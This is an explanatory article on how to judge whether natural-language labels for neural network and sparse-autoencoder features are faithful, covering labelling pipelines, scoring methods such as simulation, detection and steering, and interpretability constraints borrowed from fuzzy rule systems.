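# How to judge whether a natural-language label for a neural network feature is faithful

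## What feature labels are, how they are written and how they are scored

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what switches on one small component of a neural network, such as "plural nouns" or "citations in scientific papers". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks work internally, use labels to find the components of a language model that deal with a given subject, to follow how the model arrives at an answer, and to choose which components to alter. Because one model can have hundreds of thousands of components to describe, researchers have other language models write the labels and do most of the grading. There is no set of correct labels to grade against. A label is faithful if it matches what the component does, and much research tries to find out when a label that reads well fails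 to match.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token in each layer as a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list. The number at that position is the neuron's activation on that token, and the neuron "fires" when the number exceeds zero or another threshold the researcher picks.

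Single neurons are hard to label. Most are polysemantic, meaning that they fire in several unrelated settings. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, that is, a particular mixture of many neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to separate the mixtures again. Its input is the model's internal state at one layer, a list of numbers x. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, write its two steps as

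f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  (encoder)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec  (decoder)

The matrices W and the vectors b hold numbers that the SAE learns in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, commonly with 16,384 to 262,144 entries, of which typically fewer than 1% differ from zero on any one input. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from those few. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard training objective as the minimum of

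‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the left-hand term grows with the error of the reconstruction, the right-hand term grows with the total amount of activation, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest activations.

Each entry of f is one SAE feature, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Each feature has its own column of W_dec, called its decoder direction. When the feature is active, the decoder multiplies this column by the activation and adds the result to the reconstructed state. So a feature has an input side (what makes it fire) and an output side (what it adds). Neurons also have both sides, and researchers label them the same way as SAE units, so the word "feature" covers both.

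*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features from concepts. A feature is a number the network computes, and a concept is a characteristic that a text has or lacks, such as mentioning a dog. A label is a hypothesis that a particular feature tracks a particular concept, and it can be wrong.

### How a language model writes a label

The standard procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), they ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 on which a given neuron fired most strongly. They then showed GPT-4 those texts with the neuron's activations and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. They called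 GPT-4 again to test the explanation on text. OpenAI's announcement reported labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly.

Researchers no longer target GPT-2 neurons, but they label SAE features with much the same procedure. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded where each feature fired over ten million tokens of web text. For each feature they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature fired, listed the activation strengths underneath, and asked the open model Llama 3.1 70B for the common pattern. At their prices, a million labels cost about $200. The label should be something like "mathematics" if the marked words are "integral", "derivative" and "algebra"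 (an example from Kim and colleagues), and "misspellings" if they are "freind", "adress" and "recieve".

Paulo and colleagues prompted the model to be concise, to summarise instead of listing, and to ignore examples it found uninformative. These instructions are sensible for producing a readable label, but they also favour a tidy pattern over stray cases, which are often where a label is wrong. Using the top-activating excerpts can have a similar effect, because they may resemble one another more than they resemble the other text that activates the feature.

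*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (late 2026) describes almost the same pipeline, with labels of 10 to 20 tokens. Kim and colleagues applied it to 16,384 features and had three language models each write a label for every feature. With no correct labels to check against, they used agreement among the three as a substitute, though they concede that such agreement may reflect shared biases.

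### Three claims in one label

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a hypothesis about how a feature behaves. Readers may interpret the same label as at least three different hypotheses.

The *input claim* is that the feature fires on the inputs that the label describes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) define this exactly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat a label E as standing for a set of strings, and take the claim to mean that, for every test input q, the activation a(q) is above zero if and only if q belongs to the set. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000", "2001" and so on, as well as phrases such as "the year before 2002". A neuron that fires on all four years but also on "pizza" fails the "only if" condition.

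The *output claim* is that the feature pushes the model's output towards the concept in the label. This claim can be false even when the input claim is true. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Such a neuron might serve to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real feature that fires mainly on sentences about business competition but, when amplified, makes the model produce more language about war. Together, "business competition" and "war" suggest that the feature is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label suggests alone.

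The *identity claim* is that the label fits this feature and no other. People rely on it when they search a feature dictionary for "deception" and assume that the feature they find is the one that handles deception. A label can satisfy the input claim and still fail the identity claim, because other features may fit the same words.

Evidence for one of these claims is only weak evidence for the others. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how well labels predicted firing and how well features steered the models' output. A label that scores well on a test of the input claim therefore still needs separate tests of the other two claims.

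### Plausible labels, bad labels and bad features

A plausible label convinces a reader who has looked at a few examples, while a faithful label also holds for cases that its writer never saw. Huang and colleagues warn that an incorrect label can still be intuitive and appealing, and their audit of the GPT-2 XL labels found many like this. One neuron was labelled "days of the week". It fired on a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but it did not fire on a sentence about shopping on Thursday, and it fired on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A reader who saw only the Wednesday sentence would have had no reason to doubt the label.

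When a label fails, either the label or the feature may be at fault. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. One feature fires on the idiom "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt", although texts about trousers will not activate it. A better label would fix this. Another feature reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, and no short phrase would describe it well. Puri and colleagues accept that a feature with two unrelated triggers can still have a faithful label, as long as the label names both. This seems right, because faithfulness depends on how well the label matches the feature, and even a messy feature can be described accurately, if awkwardly.

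Kim and colleagues also separate failures of the label from failures of the SAE. The label failures are missed syntax, where the label leaves out a shared surface pattern such as a word ending, and missed context, where it leaves out a shared topic or tone. The SAE failures are noisy activation, where the examples share no pattern, and incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept with no sensible boundary. A low score alone does not show which of these failures occurred.

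There are theoretical reasons to expect some bad features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simplified SAE recovers the true features in general only if they are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three true features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the model represents them in two dimensions, where two of them partly cancel. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. A label naming the third concept would be correct, but the feature does not fire on this input even though the concept is present.

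### Purity and sensitivity

Two conditional probabilities describe how well a label fits the input side of a feature. Write "fires" for the event that an input activates the feature and "fits" for the event that the input matches the label. Then

purity = P(fits | fires)

sensitivity = P(fires | fits)

Purity is the share of the firing inputs that the label covers. It drops when the label is too narrow or the feature has triggers that the label leaves out. Sensitivity is the share of the covered inputs that fire the feature. It drops when the label is too broad or the feature doesn't fire on some examples of the concept it detects. The research organisation EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has perfect purity but poor sensitivity, because "stop" mostly occurs after other words. The label "stop after don't" has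 perfect sensitivity but lower purity, because it leaves out every "won't stop".

Both quantities depend on the collection of texts, on the threshold for firing, and on whether one counts tokens or whole passages. They also constrain each other. The probability that an input both fits and fires equals purity times P(fires), and it equally equals sensitivity times P(fits). Hence

sensitivity = purity × P(fires) / P(fits)

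If a label describes ten times as many inputs as fire the feature, its sensitivity cannot exceed 0.1, however good the purity.

The literature has no settled names for sensitivity and purity, which causes confusion. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a classifier that predicts firing, as do Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Precision, the share of the label's predictions that come true, is then sensitivity, and recall is purity. Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a classifier that detects the concept, so precision is purity and recall is sensitivity. The word "sensitivity" also has two meanings. Paulo and colleagues use it for the share of firing texts that a judge recognises from the label, while Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use it for how reliably the feature fires.

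| Source | Name for P(fits given fires), here purity | Name for P(fires given fits), here sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision |
| EleutherAI | recall | precision |
| Paulo and colleagues | sensitivity, recall | precision |
| Puri and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Tian and colleagues | no name | sensitivity |

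Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.64, which is the sensitivity, and a recall of 0.50, which is the purity, for 300 of the best-scoring GPT-2 XL labels.

Tian and colleagues measure sensitivity without using a label, which helps show whether a failure comes from the label or the feature. They show a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, ask for ten new texts of the same kind, and count how many activate it. Among 1,347 features with standard interpretability scores of at least 0.9, they found 82 that activated on half or fewer of the new texts. The quality of the new texts did not explain these failures. Human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the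 prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which Tian and colleagues attributed to labels that were too general.

### Simulation

All the common scores hand the label to a judge, a language model that has not seen the feature's activations on the test texts, and check what the judge can do with it. In simulation, the score that Bills and colleagues introduced, the judge predicts the feature's activation on every token of a text. The score is the Pearson correlation between predictions c and true activations a over n tokens:

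r = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μ_a)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the truth, and 0 is chance level.

A hypothetical feature fires on the name of a currency only when it follows an amount, as in "forty euros". Its label is "names of currencies". The judge gets two short texts.

| Token | She | paid | forty | euros | today | The | euro | fell | on | Monday |
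|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The means are 0.8 and 2, the standard deviations are 2.4 and 4, and the average product of the deviations is 6.4, so r = 6.4 / (2.4 × 4) = 0.67. If we replace the second text with "The dog slept on Monday", the judge correctly predicts zero throughout it, and r rises to 1. The judge's prediction of 10 where the true value was 8 doesn't lower r, because correlation ignores scale. The label is the same as before, and r rises only because the test no longer includes the one word that revealed the label's error.

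Real tests carry the same risk. According to Huang and colleagues, each published GPT-2 XL score rests on ten texts, five with top activations and five drawn at random, and random texts seldom contain the near misses that would show that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues list this top-and-random sampling among the practices that fail their basic sanity checks. Simulation is still used, however, and is one of the four scores that van der Ben, Roch and colleagues compare in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

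### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to produce or weigh a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features, with the same judge and 100 texts per feature, would cost $3,600 with the cheaper variant of simulation and $588 with detection. They also argued that the main thing to predict is whether an SAE feature fires at all, since it is inactive on nearly all text.

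In *detection* the judge receives the label and five texts at a time, and answers 1 or 0 for each: does this text contain what the label describes? In their main experiments Paulo and colleagues used 100 firing texts, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 texts on which the feature is silent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (firing texts marked 1 / all firing texts + silent texts marked 0 / all silent texts)

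Guessing yields 0.5. With equal numbers of firing and silent texts this is the same as plain accuracy.

Suppose the currency feature fires on 500 texts in a collection of 100,000, and another 2,000 texts mention a currency without an amount. Every firing text fits the label, so purity is 1. Only 500 of the 2,500 texts that fit the label fire the feature, so sensitivity is 0.2. In a detection test, suppose the judge recognises 95 of 100 firing texts. About two of 100 random silent texts will mention a currency, and the judge marks those two wrongly and the other 98 correctly. The label gets a high score, ½ × (0.95 + 0.98) = 0.965, even though it is wrong about four in five of the texts it describes. If all 100 silent texts mention a currency instead, the judge marks every one of them wrongly and the score falls to 0.475. The fault is in the label rather than the feature, since "names of currencies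 after an amount" would score well on both tests.

*Fuzzing* applies the same idea to tokens. The judge sees texts with certain tokens marked, sometimes the ones on which the feature fires and sometimes others, and decides whether every marked token fits the label. The score is again balanced accuracy. Because the tokens are already marked, a label can score well by naming the right words even if it gets their context wrong. Paulo and colleagues report a feature whose label was roughly "linking verbs that give more information about a subject, mostly in formal or descriptive writing". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" clearly fits the label, but 0.43 on detection, because almost any sentence contains a linking verb. Another label, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could tell a link from other text but could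 not predict which parts of the link would make the feature fire. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

Detection is probably the most common score in 2026, largely because of SAEBench, a public suite of SAE tests. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows SAEBench's protocol, with GPT-4o-mini as both writer and judge. Van der Ben and colleagues compute detection and fuzzing as areas under a curve instead of balanced accuracies, so papers do not always use the same formula for these scores. Their fourth score, "purity", comes from Puri and colleagues. It averages the share of texts that fit the label over every possible firing threshold, so it is related to purity as defined above but is not the same measure. The test items can also have defects, such as the structural shortcuts discussed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading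 Them* (2026).

### Generation

A generation score reverses the direction of the test. A language model reads the label and writes new texts that ought to fire the feature, and the researcher runs them through the original model. In the version of Gur-Arieh and colleagues it writes five texts that should fire the feature and five neutral ones. Each text counts with its highest activation on any token, and the label passes if

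mean activation on the "firing" texts > mean activation on the neutral texts

This is a low bar, because any positive difference is enough. SASC, an earlier method from 2023 that Atkinson and Feucht describe, measures the size of the difference in standard deviations of the feature's activation. Puri and colleagues instead pair every generated text with every ordinary text, compute the share p of pairs in which the generated text has the higher activation, and score the label as |2p − 1|. The score is 1 for complete separation and 0 for none.

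Generation comes closer to measuring sensitivity than detection does, because every test text is written from the label. When a label is too broad, the texts that fit it but don't activate the feature may be too rare to show up in a detection test, whereas generation can produce them directly. However, the generated texts may cover only part of what the label describes. A language model asked for sentences with names of currencies may write only about prices, which activate the feature every time, and never produce "the euro fell", on which the feature might not fire. Generation scores are current practice. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses one called generative accuracy, together with the input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

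### Output-based scores

None of the scores so far touches the output claim. To test it, researchers interfere with the feature while the model is writing. The usual interference is steering, which Wang and colleagues write as

x_steer = x + α m v

where v is the feature's decoder direction, m a typical scale such as its highest recorded activation, and α the strength that the researcher chooses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues let the model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" while they amplify the feature in question, and then do the same with two features picked at random. A judge sees the label and the three sets of texts and has to say which set belongs to the label. Guessing would succeed one time in three.

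Puri and colleagues measure how much of the concept steering can produce. With R₀ as the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max as the highest share at any steering strength, the score is

(R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if steering never raises the share. If 10% of continuations mention war with the feature at zero and 55% do at the best strength, the score is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. Paulo and colleagues use a probability instead. Their intervention score is the average of log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | ordinary text), where p is the probability that a judge model assigns to the words of the label after reading the text. Strong steering can make almost any output easy to describe, so they compare features only at equal strength, which they measure by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

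Bills and colleagues had already proposed ablation scoring, which takes the model's output into account. They replace the neuron's true activations with those the judge predicts from the label, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change caused by fixing the neuron at its mean. Because ablation scoring took a lot of compute, they mostly used correlation as a proxy. Although it intervenes on the model, ablation scoring still tests the input claim, because all the judge predicts is when the neuron fires. However, a wrong prediction lowers the score more on tokens where the neuron makes a difference to the output.

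## The constraints fuzzy rule designers place on words, and how they carry over to labels

The scores above measure how well a label does on a particular test, but they don't determine which tests a faithful label should pass. Designers of fuzzy rule systems, programs that compute with words such as "cold" and "high", had a similar problem in the 1990s. They assign each word a mathematical function, and in many systems the functions had stopped matching the words. So the designers set constraints that a function must meet before a word can stand for it.

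### Fuzzy sets and if-then rules

A fuzzy set, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, contains things to a degree, whereas an ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't. Its membership function A gives every value x in some range a number A(x) from 0 to 1. A linguistic term is a word whose meaning inside the system is a fuzzy set. A linguistic variable, such as temperature, has several terms, whose fuzzy sets together form a fuzzy partition of the range.

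Suppose a heating system uses the words "cold", "warm" and "hot" for room temperature. Membership in "cold" is 1 up to 10 °C and then falls in a straight line to 0 at 18 °C. Membership in "warm" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range, stays at 1 until 22 °C, and falls to 0 at 30 °C. Membership in "hot" rises from 0 to 1 between 22 °C and 30 °C and stays there. At a temperature x between 10 °C and 18 °C, cold(x) = (18 − x)/8 and warm(x) = (x − 10)/8.

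| Temperature | cold | warm | hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 °C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 14 °C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 28 °C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The system acts through if-then rules:

- IF temperature is cold THEN heater power is 100%
- IF temperature is warm THEN heater power is 30%
- IF temperature is hot THEN heater power is 0%

A rule fires to the degree that its condition holds. If rule q has firing strength w_q and conclusion θ_q, the output of this simple kind of system (a zero-order Takagi–Sugeno system) is the weighted average

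ŷ = Σ w_q θ_q / Σ w_q

At 12 °C the first rule fires with strength 0.75 and the second with strength 0.25, so the heater runs at 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 30 = 82.5%. When a rule has two conditions, such as "temperature is cold and humidity is high", its firing strength is the smaller of the two memberships or their product, depending on the design.

Real fuzzy rule systems can be small. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, reproduces eight rules from a textile expert for predicting the colour yield of dyed polyester from temperature, time and dye concentration. One rule predicts a medium yield if the temperature is high and the concentration is low. Anyone who works in textile dyeing can read such a rule and dispute it.

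### How fuzzy models lost their readable meaning

An expert who writes rules by hand starts with the words and draws the fuzzy sets to fit them. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, describe this as the usual practice from 1965 to about 1990, when researchers assumed that fuzzy systems were readable. In the 1990s researchers turned to problems too complex for hand-written rules and used learning algorithms to derive the sets and rules from data. The algorithms optimised accuracy, and nothing kept a set called "warm" close to what people call warm.

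Destercke, Guillaume and Charnomordic (2008) examine one of these algorithms in *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares*. The original algorithm makes a rule from every example in the data and puts a bell-shaped fuzzy set around every value in the example, so a variable ends up with as many fuzzy sets as it has distinct values. For a sample of 106 examples, many of the resulting curves are nearly identical, and nobody could find a different word for each. The algorithm then keeps the rules that account for most of the variation in the output, which makes the system smaller but doesn't make the remaining sets any easier to name.

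Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, note that unreadable partitions like these appear in an enormous number of papers. They argue that a fuzzy system with such partitions has lost any advantage over a neural network.

Mencar (2009), in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Information Granules*, points out that finding a set for a word is easier than finding a word for a set. A designer who starts with a word can usually match it to an existing reference set. But there are far more possible sets than words, so most sets have no word that fits. People who label neural network features always work in the harder direction, from set to word, which is part of the difficulty.

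### Cointension, the property that the constraints serve

The data-driven models had lost cointension, another of Zadeh's terms. A word is cointensive with a formal set if the ordinary concept behind the word picks out nearly the same things as the set. Mencar asks for a large overlap rather than identity, because the meaning of a word is subjective and nobody can determine it exactly.

Alonso and colleagues call cointension the essence of interpretability and distinguish it from readability, which depends on how much a reader has to keep in mind. Five hundred rules with well-chosen words may be cointensive but unreadable, while three short rules may be readable even though their fuzzy set for "warm" doesn't match what people mean by the word. Likewise, a label for a neural network feature can be plausible without being faithful.

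Designers cannot inspect the concept in a user's head, so they constrain the mathematics, which they can inspect. Each constraint is a condition that a fuzzy set should meet for an ordinary word to fit it. *Interpretability constraints for fuzzy information granulation* (Mencar and Fanelli, 2008) surveyed the constraints in use and found no agreement on which to adopt.

Meeting these constraints doesn't guarantee cointension, however many a designer adopts. If we move all three sets in the heating example up by 40 degrees, 50 °C has full membership in "cold". The sets keep their shapes, order and overlaps, so almost every constraint still holds, but nobody would accept the words as descriptions of those temperatures. A broken constraint is therefore evidence that a word doesn't fit, while meeting them all shows only that some set of words could fit.

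### Constraints on a single set

*Normality* requires at least one value x to have full membership, A(x) = 1. If "hot" peaked at 0.6, no temperature would count as fully hot, which would be an odd meaning for the word. Mencar adds the technical reason that a set without a full member counts as partly included in the empty set.

*Continuity* forbids jumps in the membership function. A room at 17.9 °C should not count as fully cold if one at 18.1 °C is not cold at all. The justification is that words like "cold" describe stimuli that vary smoothly, so membership should vary smoothly too.

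*Convexity* requires that a value between two others belong to the set at least as much as the lesser of them:

if x < y < z, then A(y) ≥ min(A(x), A(z))

If 5 °C and 15 °C are both cold to some degree, then 10 °C must be at least as cold as 15 °C. The membership function may rise and then fall, but it may not rise again. A fuzzy set with this property is called convex. Alonso Moral, Castiello and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretability Constraints and Criteria for Fuzzy Systems* that this differs from the convexity of functions in calculus. For example, a bell curve defines a convex fuzzy set even though it is not a convex function.

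Mencar allows exceptions to convexity. Membership in "mealtime" peaks in the morning, at midday and in the evening, and is low in between. He accepts the word because it is a compound that stands for "breakfast or lunch or dinner".

### Constraints on a group of words

*Distinguishability* requires different words to have clearly different sets. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, list the common ways to measure it. One is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union:

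J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Another is the possibility measure, which is the highest degree to which any single value belongs to both:

P(A, B) = sup min(A(x), B(x)), taken over all x

Low values mean that the sets are easy to tell apart. For "cold" and "warm", P is 0.5, which occurs at 14 °C. The Jaccard index uses the areas under the curves. On a scale from 0 to 40 °C, "cold" has area 14, "warm" has area 12 and their overlap has area 2, so J = 2 / (14 + 12 − 2) ≈ 0.08.

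*Coverage* requires every value to have a word. For every x, at least one set in the partition must have A(x) ≥ α, and designers usually take α = 0.5. If we delete "warm" from the heating example, the system can describe a room at 20 °C only as "not cold and not hot".

Coverage and distinguishability conflict. Let h be the height at which the falling curve for "cold" crosses the rising curve for "warm". At that temperature neither word fits better than h, so h is the worst coverage on the stretch where one curve falls and the other rises. It is also the highest degree to which any temperature belongs to both sets, so it is their possibility measure too. In the heating example h is 0.5. Suppose we widen both sets, so that "cold" stays at 1 until 12 °C and reaches 0 at 20 °C, and "warm" starts at 8 °C and reaches 1 at 16 °C. They now cross at 0.75. Coverage improves, but 14 °C is both quite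 cold and quite warm. If we instead narrow the sets until "cold" ends at 14 °C and "warm" begins there, they no longer overlap, but neither word fits 14 °C. Designers usually settle for a crossing at 0.5, according to Alonso and colleagues.

*Relation preservation* requires the sets to stand in the same relations as the words. Bodenhofer and Bauer give the general form. Let S(u) be the set attached to word u, R a relation between words, and Q the matching relation between sets. Then

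R(u, v) ⇒ Q(S(u), S(v))

for every pair of words. Two relations matter most. One is order: "cold" comes before "warm", so its set must lie lower on the scale. The other is inclusion: whatever is very cold is also cold, so the set for "very cold" must have a membership no higher than that of "cold" at every temperature.

The two researchers then derive several of the other constraints from statements about words alone. In the heating example, these statements include that "cold and at least warm" describes nothing, that "cold or warm" means the same as "at most warm", and that "at most warm or hot" covers everything. They compute "and" as max(a + b − 1, 0) and "or" as min(a + b, 1), where a and b are the two memberships. At 14 °C, "cold" and "warm" each have degree 0.5, so "cold and warm" has degree 0 and "cold or warm" has degree 1. With these definitions, they prove that normal sets respect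 all the statements if and only if the sets are in the right order, are convex, and have memberships that add up to 1 at every point.

For words on a scale, convexity and coverage follow from how people use the words, not from taste. Given the shape of the slopes, the proof leaves only four numbers to choose for three interpretable sets (10, 18, 22 and 30 in the heating example), whereas three trapezoid-shaped sets chosen independently need twelve. The result depends on having enough statements, though. Bodenhofer and Bauer concede that with order and basic inclusion alone, one could attach the same set to "small", "medium" and "large" without breaking any rule.

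Two further constraints apply to partitions. *Special elements* requires values with particular significance to be full members of the matching set. For example, 0 °C should be a full member of "icing point" on a scale of water temperatures. *Small number of terms* limits the words for one variable to as many as people can remember. Alonso and colleagues set the maximum at nine and consider three to five convenient. The maximum comes from George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds seven items, plus or minus two. Mencar notes that psychologists have disputed this estimate and that later experiments found smaller limits.

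### Constraints on rules

*Description length* is the number of conditions and conclusions in a rule, and designers want it low. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, cite one recommendation of at most three conditions and another of at most seven. They chose three input variables with three terms each for their model of a desalination process. The number of possible rules is the number of terms per variable raised to the power of the number of variables, so even this model has 3³ = 27 possible rules. With ten variables, it would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

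*Few rules firing at once* limits how many rules fire on each input. If forty rules fire, a user can't work out which of them produced the output. In the heating example, at most two fire on any input.

Under the *logical view*, rules must behave like the logical statements they resemble. If the system contains "IF temperature is cold THEN heater power is 100%" and the room is fully cold, the heater must run at 100%. The rules should also obey other logical laws, such as those for "not", "and" and "or". Alonso and colleagues describe an index of cointension that measures how far a rule base obeys such laws, on the assumption that readers apply ordinary logic to anything that looks like a sentence.

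*Locality* requires each rule to have a region where it mainly determines the output. At 5 °C, one rule alone determines the heater setting. At 12 °C the setting is 82.5%, which appears in no rule, so a reader has to work it out from two. Designers accept moderate transition zones like this, which make the output change smoothly.

Coverage also applies to rule bases, where it is called completeness: every input should fire at least one rule to a sufficient degree. Destercke and colleagues measure it as the share of examples on which some rule fires above a threshold α. In their illustration, the share drops from 99% at α = 0 to 66% at α = 0.1, so a system can appear to cover nearly all its data even though a third of the examples fire rules only weakly.

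### Carrying the constraints over to features

Labels for neural network features raise the same problem, because an ordinary phrase has to fit a function that nobody designed around it. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) already surveys fuzzy systems together with learned dimensions of word meaning. Mencar and Alonso and colleagues hold that neural networks can meet the standard of interpretability only if someone processes the result afterwards to make it interpretable, and feature labelling is processing of that kind. The translation that follows is a proposal that neither literature has established, and it rests on three premises.

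The first premise is that a feature's activation, suitably scaled, acts as a membership function over texts. For a text t, let a(t) be the feature's highest activation on any token, and let a_max be its highest activation in a large reference collection. Then

μ(t) = a(t) / a_max

lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 wherever the feature is silent. Formally that is all a fuzzy set needs. The weak point is what the number means. At 12 °C, "cold to degree 0.75" is a statement about the word "cold" that a designer chose. An activation at 75% of the maximum might reflect how central the concept is to the text, how clear the evidence for it is, or neither. The scale is also fragile. If a feature usually fires at 8 and a single odd text reaches 40, every ordinary case drops to 0.2. Criteria that depend only on which of two texts fires the feature more strongly escape this problem, because scaling doesn't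 change the order, and they are the safer ones to carry over.

The second premise is that the label names a concept that each text t fits to some degree, C(t). The yes-or-no concepts of Peng and colleagues are the special case where C(t) is always 0 or 1. Nobody can observe C directly, but people or a judge model can rate texts for fit. Designers of fuzzy rules seldom had comparable ratings. With a judge's ratings, we can compare the concept with the set text by text instead of relying only on the set's shape, though the comparison is only as good as the judge.

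The third premise is that a label's faithfulness to what fires the feature is cointension between C and μ. Graded versions of the two quantities from the previous section express it:

graded purity = Σ min(μ(t), C(t)) / Σ μ(t)

graded sensitivity = Σ min(μ(t), C(t)) / Σ C(t)

where the sums run over all texts. If every value is 0 or 1, these are simply purity and sensitivity. The Jaccard index combines them, since in the all-or-nothing case

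1/J = 1/purity + 1/sensitivity − 1

For the feature that fires on a currency after an amount, the label "names of currencies" has purity 1 and sensitivity 0.2, which gives J = 0.2. The label and the feature share a fifth of the texts that either picks out, so in fuzzy terms the label is not cointensive with the feature.

Cointension in this sense covers only the input claim. The identity claim corresponds to distinguishability. For the output claim one has to go up to the level of rules, where the resemblance is closer than one might expect. Written out feature by feature, the decoder of a sparse autoencoder computes

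x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i

where f_i is the activation of feature i and d_i its decoder direction. This has the form of the heating controller's output: a sum of conclusions, each multiplied by the strength with which its rule fires. One can therefore read a feature as the rule "IF the text fits the label THEN add direction d_i". The decoder doesn't divide by the total firing strength, and its conclusions are directions in the model's internal state, which mean nothing to a reader until somebody finds out what they do to the model's output. The condition differs too. The controller computes its firing strengths from the sets behind the words, while the encoder computes activations without any words, and the label arrives later.

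The table gives each constraint's counterpart for labels. "Close" means the constraint and its reason both carry over, and "loose" means the constraint must be defined differently for labels or only part of its reason carries over.

| Constraint | Version for labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Normality | Some texts that plainly fit the label fire the feature at or near its maximum | Close |
| Continuity | Rewording a text without changing the concept leaves the activation roughly the same | Loose |
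| Convexity | The better a text fits the label, the more strongly the feature fires, with no dip on the way | Loose |
| Distinguishability | Features with different labels fire on different texts, and distinct features have distinct labels | Close |
| Coverage | A text that fits a label fires the feature with that label, or another feature whose label also fits | Loose |
| Relation preservation | If one label is more general than another, its feature fires wherever the other's feature does | Close |
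| Special elements | Textbook examples of the concept fire the feature strongly | Close |
| Small number of terms | None for the dictionary as a whole | Inapplicable |
| Description length | The label states few conditions | Close |
| Few rules firing at once | Few features are active on any one token | Loose |
| Logical view | A text that fits two labels fires both features, and the effect that a label names follows when its feature fires | Loose |
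| Locality | When the feature fires strongly, the effect that its label names comes mainly from that feature | Loose |

The normality constraint needs different wording for labels. Dividing a feature's activations by a_max always gives some text μ = 1, so every feature that ever fires meets the original constraint, whatever its label. The version in the table also requires the texts that activate the feature most strongly to fit the label, so a label can fail it.

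Distinguishability includes the condition that identical words get identical sets. Alonso and colleagues remark that designers may attach words to sets as they like, as long as they meet this condition. Fuzzy designers rarely discuss it because they never break it on purpose. Automatic labelling doesn't guarantee it, because each label is written separately. The result can be a collision, in which several distinct features carry the same label.

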